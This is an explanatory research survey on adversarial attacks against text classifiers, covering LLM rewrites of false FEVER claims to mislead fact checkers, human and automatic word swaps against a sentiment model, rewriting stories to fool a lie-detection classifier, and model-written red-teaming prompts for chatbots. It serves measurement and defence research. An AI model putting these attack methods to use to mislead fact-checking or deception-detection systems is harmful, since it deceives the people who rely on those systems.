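The latest version of the check works in three steps.

1. A trained extractor splits the original claim and the rewrite into atoms. An atom has a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers, which are the details that can make it true or false, such as dates, places, quantities and negation.
2. The program turns each original atom into a short sentence, and an NLI model judges whether the rewrite entails it.
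3. Fixed rules compare dates, months, quantities and words like "only", in case the NLI model overlooked a difference.

The rewrite passes only if every original atom survives:

$$H(C,C') = \prod_{a \in A(C)} \mathrm{Pres}(a, C')$$

C is the original claim, C′ the rewrite and A(C) the set of atoms in C. Pres is 1 if the atom can be recovered from the rewrite and 0 if not, so one lost atom makes the whole product 0. The two success rates are then

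$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(C'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\big] \qquad \text{VASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(C'_i, E_i) \neq y_i\big]\, H(C_i, C'_i)$$

N is the number of claims that the fact checker f got right before the attack, E is the evidence, and y is the correct label, which is always REFUTES here. The VASR measures validity and failure on the same example, so it avoids the independence assumption that potency relies on.

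One false claim reads "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", but the evidence dates the film to 2007. The claim's subject is *Reign Over Me*, the relation is "is", the object is "film", and the modifiers are "American" and "made in 2010". Mistral-7B's rewrite puts the film in 2007 and adds that some insiders claim it was shot in 2005. GPT-4.1's rewrite cites insider reports that it was an American production made in 2010. Both rewrites changed the fact checker's verdict, so both count towards the ASR. But Mistral's version leaves out 2010, so its H is 0 and only GPT-4.1's version counts towards the VASR. It was hardly a mistake for the fact checker to stop rejecting Mistral's version, because Mistral had largely corrected the claim.

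The check tests only whether the rewrite entails the original claim, so the rewrite may add new facts. This works for claims labelled REFUTES, because adding to a false claim does not make it true, but it would be wrong for the other two labels. If an attacker adds an unsupported detail to a true claim, the rewrite still contains all the original atomic claims, but the label should change to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

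### Twenty attacks with and without the check

Cen and colleagues took 400 false FEVER claims and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite each one in five ways, which gave 4,000 rewrites. The models saw the evidence but got no feedback from the fact checkers. The five types of attack adapt earlier methods:

- Colloquial rewrites use casual language or different words.
- Complex rewrites add further statements, time reasoning or ambiguous names, as Hidey and colleagues did.
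- Fact mixing blends in facts from other contexts, as GEM did.
- Omission removes or weakens a detail.
- Unsupported addition inserts a plausible detail that the evidence doesn't contain.

The targets were two fact checkers trained on FEVER. The one based on Gemma-7B had correctly rejected 375 of the original claims, and the one based on BERT had correctly rejected 331. All other figures are percentages of those claims.

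| Generator and attack | Gemma ASR | Gemma VASR | BERT ASR | BERT VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, colloquial | 17.07 | 2.40 | 12.69 | 10.27 |
| GPT-4.1, complex | 8.00 | 7.47 | 57.10 | 51.66 |
| GPT-4.1, fact mixing | 16.53 | 8.27 | 31.12 | 13.29 |
| GPT-4.1, omission | 41.07 | 2.13 | 25.08 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, unsupported addition | 2.93 | 2.93 | 11.18 | 11.18 |
| Mistral-7B, colloquial | 40.53 | 4.80 | 25.68 | 9.67 |
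| Mistral-7B, complex | 68.27 | 8.80 | 90.03 | 15.11 |
| Mistral-7B, fact mixing | 37.07 | 4.27 | 58.61 | 14.20 |
| Mistral-7B, omission | 78.40 | 0.27 | 49.85 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, unsupported addition | 41.87 | 6.67 | 38.97 | 12.69 |

Mistral's omission attack had the highest ASR against the Gemma checker but the lowest VASR. It changed 294 verdicts, but only one of those rewrites passed the check. The instructions explain much of this, since the attack removes or weakens details and the check requires every detail to survive. Someone who had only the ASR would still have picked it as the best attack on that fact checker.

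The comparison between generators also changes when VASR replaces ASR. Averaged over the five attacks, Mistral changed 53% of the Gemma checker's verdicts and GPT-4.1 changed 17%, but their average VASRs were almost equal, at 5.0% and 4.6%. Against the BERT checker, Mistral had a higher average ASR than GPT-4.1 (53% vs. 27%) but a lower average VASR (10% vs. 18%).

Of the 2,644 apparent successes, 642 (24%) passed. The program flagged 93% of the 2,002 failures for losing or weakening a detail and 60% for replacing the false statement with something the evidence supports, and many had both faults. The second fault is more serious for an attack, because the fact checker's new verdict may be correct. Embedding similarity would not have caught these failures. Among GPT-4.1's successes against the BERT checker, omission rewrites were on average more similar to the originals than complex ones were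 (0.84 against 0.80), but only 6% of the omission rewrites passed, compared with 90% of the complex ones.

Cen and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid successes. They prompted a model with the original claim and the diagnosed fault, and asked for the smallest edit that would restore the missing or altered detail without correcting the claim. The repaired rewrites preserved the false statement better but were somewhat less effective at misleading the fact checker. This fits the main result, because a rewrite that succeeded by dropping the false detail has little other means of misleading the fact checker once that detail is restored.

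### How often the check is wrong

Two experts judged 400 of the rewrites by hand, 40 for each combination of generator and attack. Their agreement before discussion was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *AtomEval* reports the program's accuracy against their final labels as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Humans: valid | Humans: invalid | Total |
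|---|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| Program rejected | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The program missed 10 of 180 valid rewrites (5.6%) and accepted 40 of 220 invalid ones (18.2%). Splitting the claim into atoms helped, since a version that judged the whole claim directly accepted 110 of the invalid rewrites (50%).

A false-accept rate of 18% matters little for an attack that usually produces valid rewrites, but a great deal for one that rarely does. Let v be the share of an attack's apparent successes that are valid. If the program made errors at the same rate on every attack, the share it accepted would be

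$$0.944\,v + 0.182\,(1-v)$$

For an attack with an ASR of 60%, the reported VASR would compare with the true one as follows:

| Valid share of successes (%) | True VASR (%) | Reported VASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

In the third row, the reported score is more than four times the true score, and almost four in five accepted rewrites are invalid. An attack that never produced a valid rewrite would still appear to succeed on about one claim in nine.

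The omission results show that the errors are not evenly distributed across attacks. At a false-accept rate of 18%, about 53 of Mistral's 294 omission successes against the Gemma checker would have passed even if all were invalid, giving a VASR of about 14%. Only one passed, so the program must be very good at rejecting omission rewrites, and the VASR of 0.27% cannot be much inflated. The 40 false accepts in the audit must therefore come mainly from other attacks. If all 80 omission rewrites in the audit were invalid and the program rejected every one, it accepted 40 of the other 140 invalid rewrites, or 29%. The VASRs of the other attacks could then be more inflated than the overall error rate suggests.

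A standard formula can correct for such errors if they don't depend on the attack. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers:

$$v = \frac{a - s}{r - s}$$

Again, v is the valid share, a is the share of all examples that the program accepts, r is the share of valid ones it accepts, and s is the share of invalid ones it accepts. In the audit, r is 0.944 and s is 0.182. The program accepted 11.8% of Mistral's colloquial successes against the Gemma checker, which gives a valid share of −8% under the formula. The result is negative for 10 of the 20 combinations of attack and target, so the pooled error rates cannot be right for all of them. Having too few human labels can also produce negative results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one type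 for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

Correcting a judge model's scores with pooled error rates can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, where the judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the more accurate model look less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference.

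There are two further reasons for caution about the 18%. The experts' sample came from all the rewrites, but the VASR depends only on those that changed a verdict, and invalid rewrites may be more common among them. The NLI model inside the check, like both target systems, was trained partly on FEVER, so it may share some of their weaknesses.

### Keeping the statement and keeping the label

The experts judged whether each rewritten claim still made the original false statement, so the audit measures how well the program applies its own definition of validity. Thorne and colleagues used a different definition, which requires the claim to have the right label.

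A rewrite can change a claim's meaning without changing its correct label. GPT-4.1 changed the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk" to "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture." The program rejects this rewrite because a piece of furniture need not be a desk. But *Danger UXB* is a television series, so the evidence refutes the new claim just as clearly. This rewrite did not mislead the fact checker, but if it had, the VASR would have left out a real error.

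The opposite case is more worrying. Another of GPT-4.1's rewrites describes Danger UXB as a type of desk "which shares its name with a well-known British television series". Cen and colleagues list it as a valid success because it still calls Danger UXB a desk. But read literally, the claim is now about a different thing with the same name, so evidence about the series does not refute it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO would be a reasonable answer. The GPT-4.1 rewrite of the *Reign Over Me* claim has a milder form of this problem, because evidence about the film's date does not settle what insiders reported.

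The desk example comes from the complex rewrites, which are allowed to use ambiguous names. These rewrites also have the highest VASR in the results, 51.66% for GPT-4.1 against the BERT checker. It is unknown how many of those 171 successes changed the subject in this way, and a person would have to check them against the evidence to find out.

Checking atoms one at a time can also miss a false impression created by true statements. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan arranged true statements into misleading stories. Evaluators that checked each fact separately scored below 65% on ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 50%. These stories are much longer than FEVER claims, but a complex rewrite with several events and dates could mislead in the same way.

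The April 2026 version of *AtomEval* shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the definition of a valid rewrite. In that version, only an inconsistent relation made a rewrite invalid. Lost facts, contradictions and changes of topic lowered other scores but did not affect the VASR. An omission attack by Qwen2.5-32B had an ASR of 55.50% and a VASR of 52.00%, even though 44% of the original atoms were missing on average by that version's measure. The measure may have counted some paraphrased atoms as missing.

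One of the April examples starts from the claim that a CEO resigned in 2020 because of a scandal. In the rewrite, the CEO left "under debated circumstances" in the early 2020s. The rewrite keeps the relation but drops the exact year and the scandal. If the evidence shows that the CEO resigned in 2021 after a dispute over strategy, the original is false and the rewrite is true. The later definition correctly excludes such a rewrite.

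The two versions also used different target systems and prompts, and some different generators, so the fall from 52.00% to 0.27% does not measure the effect of the stricter definition. Mistral-7B allows a closer comparison because it appears in both. In April, its omission attack scored 36.68% on ASR and 20.60% on VASR, so more than half of its successes counted as valid. In the later version, 1 of its 459 successes across both targets was valid. A change that large is hard to explain without the stricter definition, but the April prompts also included a firm instruction to preserve the falsehood, which may have produced more faithful rewrites. Scoring the same rewrites under both definitions would separate the two effects.

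### Auditing an attack by hand

In an audit that tests the label directly, annotators should first read the new claim and the evidence, without the original claim or its recorded label, and choose SUPPORTS, REFUTES, NOT ENOUGH INFO or "no clear answer". If the researcher also wants to know whether the new claim still says the same thing as the original, the annotators should see the original only after they have chosen. Including some unmodified claims in the same batch will show how often people disagree with FEVER's labels even without an attack.

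The annotators also shouldn't know which attack produced a claim or what any program decided about it. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed the judge model's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge biases annotators towards it. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which annotators labelled 100 outputs without seeing the judge's verdict, its reasons, or the model and method behind each output. However, only 22 of the outputs were labelled by both annotators. They agreed on 20 of these, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 72% to 97%.

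Two people should therefore label every claim in the audit. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a trial round of 40 to 50 items, after which the annotators discuss their disagreements and clarify the definitions. The trial claims should not count in the final estimate, since the annotators have discussed them. In the main round, the researcher saves both sets of labels before any discussion and computes the agreement from those. Cohen's kappa is

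$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where Pₒ is the share of claims on which the annotators agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the claims have the same label, as with an attack that rarely produces valid rewrites. Suppose two annotators judge 100 rewrites. Both call 94 invalid and one valid. They disagree on the other five, with the first annotator calling two of them valid and the second calling the other three valid. They agree on 95%, but they would be expected to agree on 93.2% by chance, so kappa is only 0.26. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable with unbalanced labels. In this example it is 0.95. The two measures can also differ widely on real data. For one question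 in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the annotators agreed on 74.2% of cases, which gave a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.60.

The two annotators agreed on only one of the six rewrites that either of them considered valid. Readers can't see this from either statistic, but they can from the four underlying counts, so the paper should include those counts beside whichever statistic the researcher chooses. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, as James points out, because two people can misread the guidelines in the same way. Low agreement, like that of the linguists who labelled GEM's drafts, may mean that many claims have no clear answer, and a third person's vote would only hide that.

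The sample should come from the apparent successes, separately for each attack and target. *AtomEval* used 40 rewrites for each generator and attack, and *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, used 30 for each combination of attack, target and dataset. With samples of this size, the margin of error for a single combination can reach 15 to 18 percentage points, which is small enough to identify an attack whose rewrites are almost never valid but too large to rank two ordinary attacks. An overall average must weight each combination by its number of successes, because with equal samples an attack with few successes would otherwise count as much as one with many.

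The number of claims to read depends on the margin d that the researcher can accept. For a valid share c, and M successes to draw from,

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2\, c(1-c)}{d^2} \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/M}$$

The first formula assumes an unlimited supply of examples, and the second adjusts for a limited one. If c is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice. A margin of 5 points then requires 385 claims from an unlimited supply. For the 294 omission successes, it requires only 167, and a margin of 10 points requires 73. GPT-4.1's colloquial attack had 64 successes against the Gemma checker. A 5-point margin requires 55 of them, so the researcher may as well read them all. The adjustment applies only to the score on this test set. Conclusions about other claims also carry the sampling error of the 375 original claims.

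The VASR is the ASR multiplied by the valid share of the successes, so its margin is the margin on the valid share multiplied by the ASR. A 10-point margin on the valid share becomes 7.8 points for an attack with an ASR of 78.40%, but only 1.7 points for one with an ASR of 17.07%. Reading time is therefore most useful on the attacks with the most apparent successes.

When an attack rarely produces valid rewrites, labelling time is better spent judging its successes directly than correcting an automatic check. Suppose 5% of an attack's successes are valid and there is time to label 40 claims. Labelling 40 successes gives the valid share to within about 7 percentage points. If the 40 labels are instead used to estimate the check's error rates, and 22 of the claims turn out to be invalid, as in the average *AtomEval* sample, the corrected share has a margin of about 20 points.

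Published papers often leave out details that readers need to judge such an audit. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine descriptions of 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025. Only 18.7% mentioned training for the annotators, and 34.1% made the guidelines available. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than those that used them to build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ask researchers to report the guidelines and training, the number of annotators, how many labelled each item, how they were recruited and paid, and how quality was controlled. Papers on attacks should also give the counts of valid and invalid successes for each attack and target, so that others can recompute the score under a different definition of validity.

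## People and machines attacking the same classifier

The FEVER results do not show whether people or programs make better adversarial examples, because the attackers worked on different claims, against different systems and under different rules. In each of two other experiments, people and programs attacked the same classifier, starting from the same collection of texts. The attackers in the 2021 experiment swapped single words to make a classifier misjudge film reviews, while those in the 2026 experiment rewrote whole stories to mislead a classifier that detects lies.

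### Swapping words in film reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8% of film reviews correctly. After practising on three easier tasks, each worker received four reviews. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the sentiment and grammar. After every change, the screen showed the model's new prediction and confidence. Colours marked each word's saliency, which is how much the model's confidence changes when that word is hidden.

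The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, BAE, the faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack, and SememePSO, which replaces words with others that share their basic units of meaning. Other people then rated the sentiment of every altered review from 1 to 5. A review counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the same side of 3 as its original label.

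| Attacker | Changed the prediction (%) | Share of those that kept the sentiment (%) | Did both (%) | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 | 10.9 |
| Faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 38.2 | 86 | 33 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 35 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 | 140,956 |

The "did both" column is the product of the two columns before it, and is approximate because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. People have the lowest figure, but with 170 reviews, the gaps between them and the two weaker programs are within the margin of error. TextFooler and SememePSO have much higher figures.

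The rules made the task much harder for people. In the last practice task, where they could swap words without preserving meaning or grammar, they changed 86% of the predictions. With the rules, they changed 49%, and about two in five of those reviews no longer had their original sentiment. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowd workers.

Of the reviews that people edited without fooling the classifier, 90% kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of those that did fool it. This suggests that many of the successful edits changed the review's sentiment, so the classifier's new answer was correct.

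In one review from the study, the writer calls a film "one of the dullest movies" and describes falling asleep during it. A worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest" and made several other changes. TextFooler changed only that word, to "neatest", which turns an insult into praise. Readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it is about falling asleep. Long reviews make it easy for a careless swap to pass as valid. For example, BAE preserved the label far less often in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, which used short reviews, than in this study.

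Raters judged people's successful reviews about as natural as the programs', but the study was too small to rule out moderate differences. A grammar checker found new errors in 35% of the human reviews, compared with 22% for SememePSO, 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

### How many tries each attacker had

Mozes and colleagues emphasise that people needed only 10.9 queries to the model for each valid success, while the programs needed hundreds or thousands. The human count leaves out the queries used to colour the words by saliency. Measuring saliency takes about one query per word, so for reviews of about 230 words, the average length in Alzantot and colleagues' collection, the full human total would be close to BAE's 293. Queries also take little time compared with human work, and the workers took 111 minutes on average to attack four reviews.

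The unequal number of tries also affects the success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries and faced the same test of success. If each try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries works is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If p is 10%, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 100 almost always does. A program's queries build on one another, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but extra queries still help. No person would test 140,956 versions of a review, and SememePSO might rarely succeed if it could test only eleven. The 2021 figures therefore show what each attacker achieved with its usual effort, but not which would win with equal effort.

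### Which words people changed

In a follow-up study, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed the altered reviews that had kept their sentiment. Programs tended to substitute rare words, such as "galling" for "annoying". The words they replaced were typically 4 to 12 times as common as the substitutes. For people, the ratio was only about 1.8, so a filter that looks for unusual words would catch fewer human edits.

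The words people substituted were also closer in meaning to the originals than those chosen by three of the four programs. The exception was the faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack, which chooses substitutes using the same kind of word embeddings that the researchers used to measure closeness.

People often exchanged one opinion word for another. About 23% of the words they replaced carried sentiment, as did 21% of the words they put in. BAE replaced opinion words less often, and only 4% of its substitutes carried sentiment. Replacing opinion words is an effective way to change a sentiment classifier's prediction, but it also risks changing the review's actual sentiment. This may explain why so many successful human attacks were invalid. The follow-up study could not test that explanation because it excluded the invalid reviews.

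The coloured words seem to have mattered somewhat. Reviews in which people replaced more salient words were more likely to change the prediction, though the correlation was weak (0.26). The model's confidence fell mostly within the first six changes. The same workers might have used other strategies if the screen had shown different information.

### Rewriting stories to mislead a lie detector

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, removed the restriction to single words. They used texts from Hippocorpus, a collection of short personal stories. Some writers described an event from their own past six months, while others made up a story from a brief summary of someone else's event. The target classifier, based on a recent relative of BERT called ModernBERT, told the true stories from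 the invented ones with 78% accuracy.

These rewrites are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because a careful reader cannot tell which label is correct. People detect lies barely better than chance, and the label depends on whether the writer lived through the event. The original label remains valid only if the rewrite preserves the facts. If an attacker adds an invented detail to a true story, the story becomes partly false, and "deceptive" becomes a defensible answer.

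The researchers recruited 330 people and ran the language model Llama 3.3 the same number of times. Each person or run received one story and had up to ten attempts to reverse the classifier's verdict. After each attempt, the attacker saw the new verdict and the classifier's confidence, and the attempts ended once the verdict changed. Both kinds of attacker had instructions to preserve the meaning, write naturally and grammatically, and stay within 20 words of the original length. All the stories came from a pool of 262 that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence.

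After exclusions, 223 human sequences and 278 model sequences remained. The table shows how often each attacker reversed the verdict.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% (48 of 92) | 4.2% (5 of 118) |
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% (69 of 131) | 90.6% (145 of 160) |

Pfründer and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. They correctly expected people to be better at making true stories look invented. They also expected people to need fewer attempts overall, but people took about 4.5 attempts to reach their best result and Llama about 3.0. People had been more efficient than word-swapping programs, but they were not more efficient than a language model that could rewrite a whole story at once.

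### Why the model succeeded in only one direction

Llama's ordinary style was enough to get some invented stories past this classifier. In a control test, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase each story once, without mentioning lies or a classifier, and 35.4% of the invented stories then passed as true. With the attack instructions, the first attempt succeeded on 53.8%, so about two thirds of that success rate required no instruction to deceive. Some of the control test's success may not come from Llama's style, since stories chosen for high confidence tend to score less extremely after any change. With either prompt, a single attempt almost never changed the classifier's label for a true story.

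The wording of the rewrites fits this explanation. According to reality monitoring theory, accounts of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail and fewer signs of reasoning than invented ones. The researchers scored the texts by counting words of each kind. People lowered the score by 2.96 points when they wanted a true story to look invented, and raised it by 0.81 points when they wanted an invented story to look true. Llama raised it by more than 2 points in both tasks. It kept making true stories look truer even with feedback after every attempt.

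People reported a wider range of tactics. One person removed specific details, such as the food in a story, and another wrote that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Changing details was more common among successful attackers (30.8%) than unsuccessful ones (12.3%). However, removing a detail can also change what a text says, as it did in the omission attacks on FEVER claims.

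### Why AUC fell further under human attack

The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.59 after the human attack and 0.77 after Llama's. The order was reversed for accuracy, which was 48% after the human attack and 46% after Llama's.

The two measures disagree because accuracy depends on which side of 50% a story falls, while AUC depends only on how often true stories score above invented ones. Suppose the classifier had started with 90% confidence in every verdict. The average changes in the experiment would then give these truthfulness scores:

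| Stories | Before (%) | After human attack (%) | After Llama's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 56 | 81 |
| Invented | 10 | 49 | 69 |

People lowered the scores of true stories and raised those of invented ones, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Llama raised the invented stories' scores above 50%, but the true stories still scored higher. Requiring a higher score before accepting a story as true could therefore recover part of the classifier's accuracy against Llama, but would help much less against people. However, Llama's sequences ended as soon as the verdict changed, so it had no chance to raise the invented stories' scores further, as a determined attacker would.

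Pfründer and colleagues compare both results with an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks, but this comparison understates the damage. The classifier scored 0.86 on the full test set of 505 stories. The attackers worked only on stories that it had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its AUC on those stories was necessarily 1.00 before the attacks.

Llama's rewrites were also easy to recognise. A simple statistical model using 30 linguistic features separated them from the original stories with no errors on 114 test texts. Its accuracy for human rewrites was 70%.

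### Whose rewrites kept the meaning

To check validity, 349 other people read three-sentence summaries of the events and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically a story followed from its summary. The original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated human rewrites, one by one, until they no longer had strong statistical evidence that the human average differed from the original average. They removed 70 of 293 human sequences (24%) and none of Llama's.

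The researchers dropped 52 of Llama's 330 sequences because at least one rewrite in each was too short. People could not submit rewrites that were too short, because the web page rejected any text outside the length limits.

The meaning check is weaker than these exclusions suggest. It compares averages, so it doesn't establish that each of the 70 human rewrites had lost its meaning, and a bad rewrite by Llama could stay in because the others scored well. A three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story's details, so raters could not notice changes to them. They may also have rated fluent prose as more realistic regardless of its content.

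If every sequence removed for meaning or length counts as a failure, people succeeded in 117 of 293 cases (40%) and Llama in 150 of 330 (45%). The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so neither was clearly better overall. The large differences were between the two tasks.

In the 2021 experiment's published tables, 58% of the successful human examples kept their sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% of the automatic ones. Pfründer and colleagues describe the reverse, with automatic examples losing much of their validity under strict rules and human ones more often staying valid. The sharp drop for automatic attacks comes from Morris and colleagues' test of stricter filters.

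In both experiments, people changed the meaning more often than the programs did. In the FEVER 2.0 contest, by contrast, more than 80% of the claims from two of the three qualifying teams were correct. The contest teams wrote new claims and chose the labels themselves, so they could pick a label that fitted. The workers in the two experiments had to keep a label that someone else had assigned while trying to make a classifier predict a different one.

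### How far the lie-detection result carries

The experiment used one classifier, trained on a single collection of stories, Hippocorpus. The classifier's accuracy on four other sets of true and deceptive texts was only 51% to 59%, so a rewrite that misled it may have exploited a quirk of Hippocorpus instead of a general sign of lying. People's success in both directions is good evidence that they can attack this classifier, but much weaker evidence that they know what lies look like.

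Llama 3.3 was the strongest overall of the three open models the researchers tried, but Qwen 3 was the best of them at making true stories look invented. On that task, Qwen 3 reduced the classifier's confidence by 17 points on average, compared with about 10 for Llama and Gemma 4, and 34 for people. All three models worked from the same kind of prompt, without examples. The researchers did not test the much stronger commercial models of 2026.

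An attack's success can depend heavily on the prompt. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had GPT-4-turbo rewrite invented stories from the same collection. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance (51%) when they tailored the rewriting to it, but otherwise stayed between 63% and 78%. A prompt that listed the signs of an invented story might likewise raise Llama's 4.2%, but nobody has tested this on true stories.

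The human participants were not experts either. Each attacked a single story, without the practice tasks of the 2021 study, and half finished within about 26 minutes. Practice might help them succeed more often, preserve meaning more accurately, or both.

### Tests that models write for chat systems

Models also write test questions for chat systems, where the question often has no label to preserve and the main difficulty is judging the reply. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive. Training the question-writing model further raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". Milder training produced questions about as difficult and varied as those written by paid workers. The classifier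 makes mistakes, so the researchers suggest that people or other classifiers confirm what it flags. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* used models to write questions with fixed answers, and crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, generated test prompts from published fact-checks in three languages and used a model to judge the replies. People checked 200 of its judgements. Agreement among two reviewers and the judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for the American sample but 0.65 for the Indian one, where one reviewer was much stricter than the other. People who knew the language and the country also had to read every generated prompt to identify those that made no sense or contained no misinformation.

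## Training on adversarial data from people and from machines

Researchers also train systems on adversarial examples, hoping the systems will stop making the mistakes the examples exploit. A wrong label does more harm in training than in testing. In a test, a mislabelled claim distorts the score by one example at most, and an audit can estimate the number of such claims. Training adjusts the system's parameters to reproduce the wrong label, which also affects its answers to other claims.

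The size of that change depends on how improbable the system finds the label. Most classifiers train by reducing the cross-entropy loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the recorded label. The system computes a score z for each label k and turns the scores into probabilities p. The gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

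where y is the recorded label. Suppose a fact checker gives a true claim a 98% probability of SUPPORTS and 1% for each of the other labels. If the recorded label is SUPPORTS, the gradient for that score is −0.02, and training changes very little. If an attack has wrongly recorded REFUTES, the gradient for REFUTES is −0.99, so the mislabelled claim pushes about 50 times as hard. A valid adversarial example can push just as hard in the right direction, but nothing in the loss separates the two. Keeping only the attacks that succeed makes matters worse, because wrong labels are usually more common among them.

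A program's mistakes also tend to repeat. If a paraphrasing program keeps dropping "only" and copying the old label, a system trained on its output will learn to ignore "only". Even when the labels are correct, a system can learn the generator's habits instead of the task. If a generator puts "not" in most of its false claims, the system can learn to answer REFUTES whenever a claim contains "not", without using the evidence. It will then do well on new claims from the same generator but no better on claims from other sources.

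### Generating questions from human examples

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a program to expand AdversarialQA, a set of human-written adversarial questions. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in a given passage. The set has 30,000 training questions, each written to defeat one of three models: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. The researchers combined it with SQuAD, a standard dataset of about 87,600 questions that people wrote without trying to defeat a model. Their method has five steps.

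1. **Choose passages.** The program takes the Wikipedia passages that SQuAD uses.
2. **Pick answers.** A model estimates how likely each stretch of text is to be the answer to a question, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. **Generate questions.** BART, a model that generates text, writes a question for each answer. It has learned from AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions.
4. **Filter and relabel.** Six copies of a question-answering model, trained from different random starting points, answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps it. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, that answer becomes the label. If no two agree, the program discards the question.
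5. **Retrain.** A RoBERTa model trains on 314,811 generated questions, then on the human-written ones.

The second step uses the formula

$$P_{i,j} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{s}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j \,/\, \sqrt{d}\,\big)$$

Here P is the probability that the stretch from word i to word j is an answer. The lists **s** and **e**, each with d numbers, represent word i as a possible start and word j as a possible end. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and σ turns the result into a probability.

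The fourth step, relabelling, raised the F1 score of a model trained only on generated questions from 32.4% to 45.9% on the questions written to defeat RoBERTa, the hardest part of AdversarialQA. The number of training questions hardly changed. Corrected labels are probably part of the reason, but the new answers may also have passed on what the six models had learned. With a stricter filter, which kept a question only if all six models gave the intended answer, the score was 40.3%. This filter probably discarded many of the difficult questions that make adversarial data useful. Relabelling keeps more of them, but if two models make the same mistake, their wrong answer can become the label.

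The table shows the F1 scores, in percent, on the three parts of AdversarialQA after retraining. The last column gives the share of new questions that fooled each model in a live test.

| Training data | Written to defeat BiDAF | Written to defeat BERT | Written to defeat RoBERTa | Fooled in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6 |
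| The same, plus 314,811 generated questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3 |

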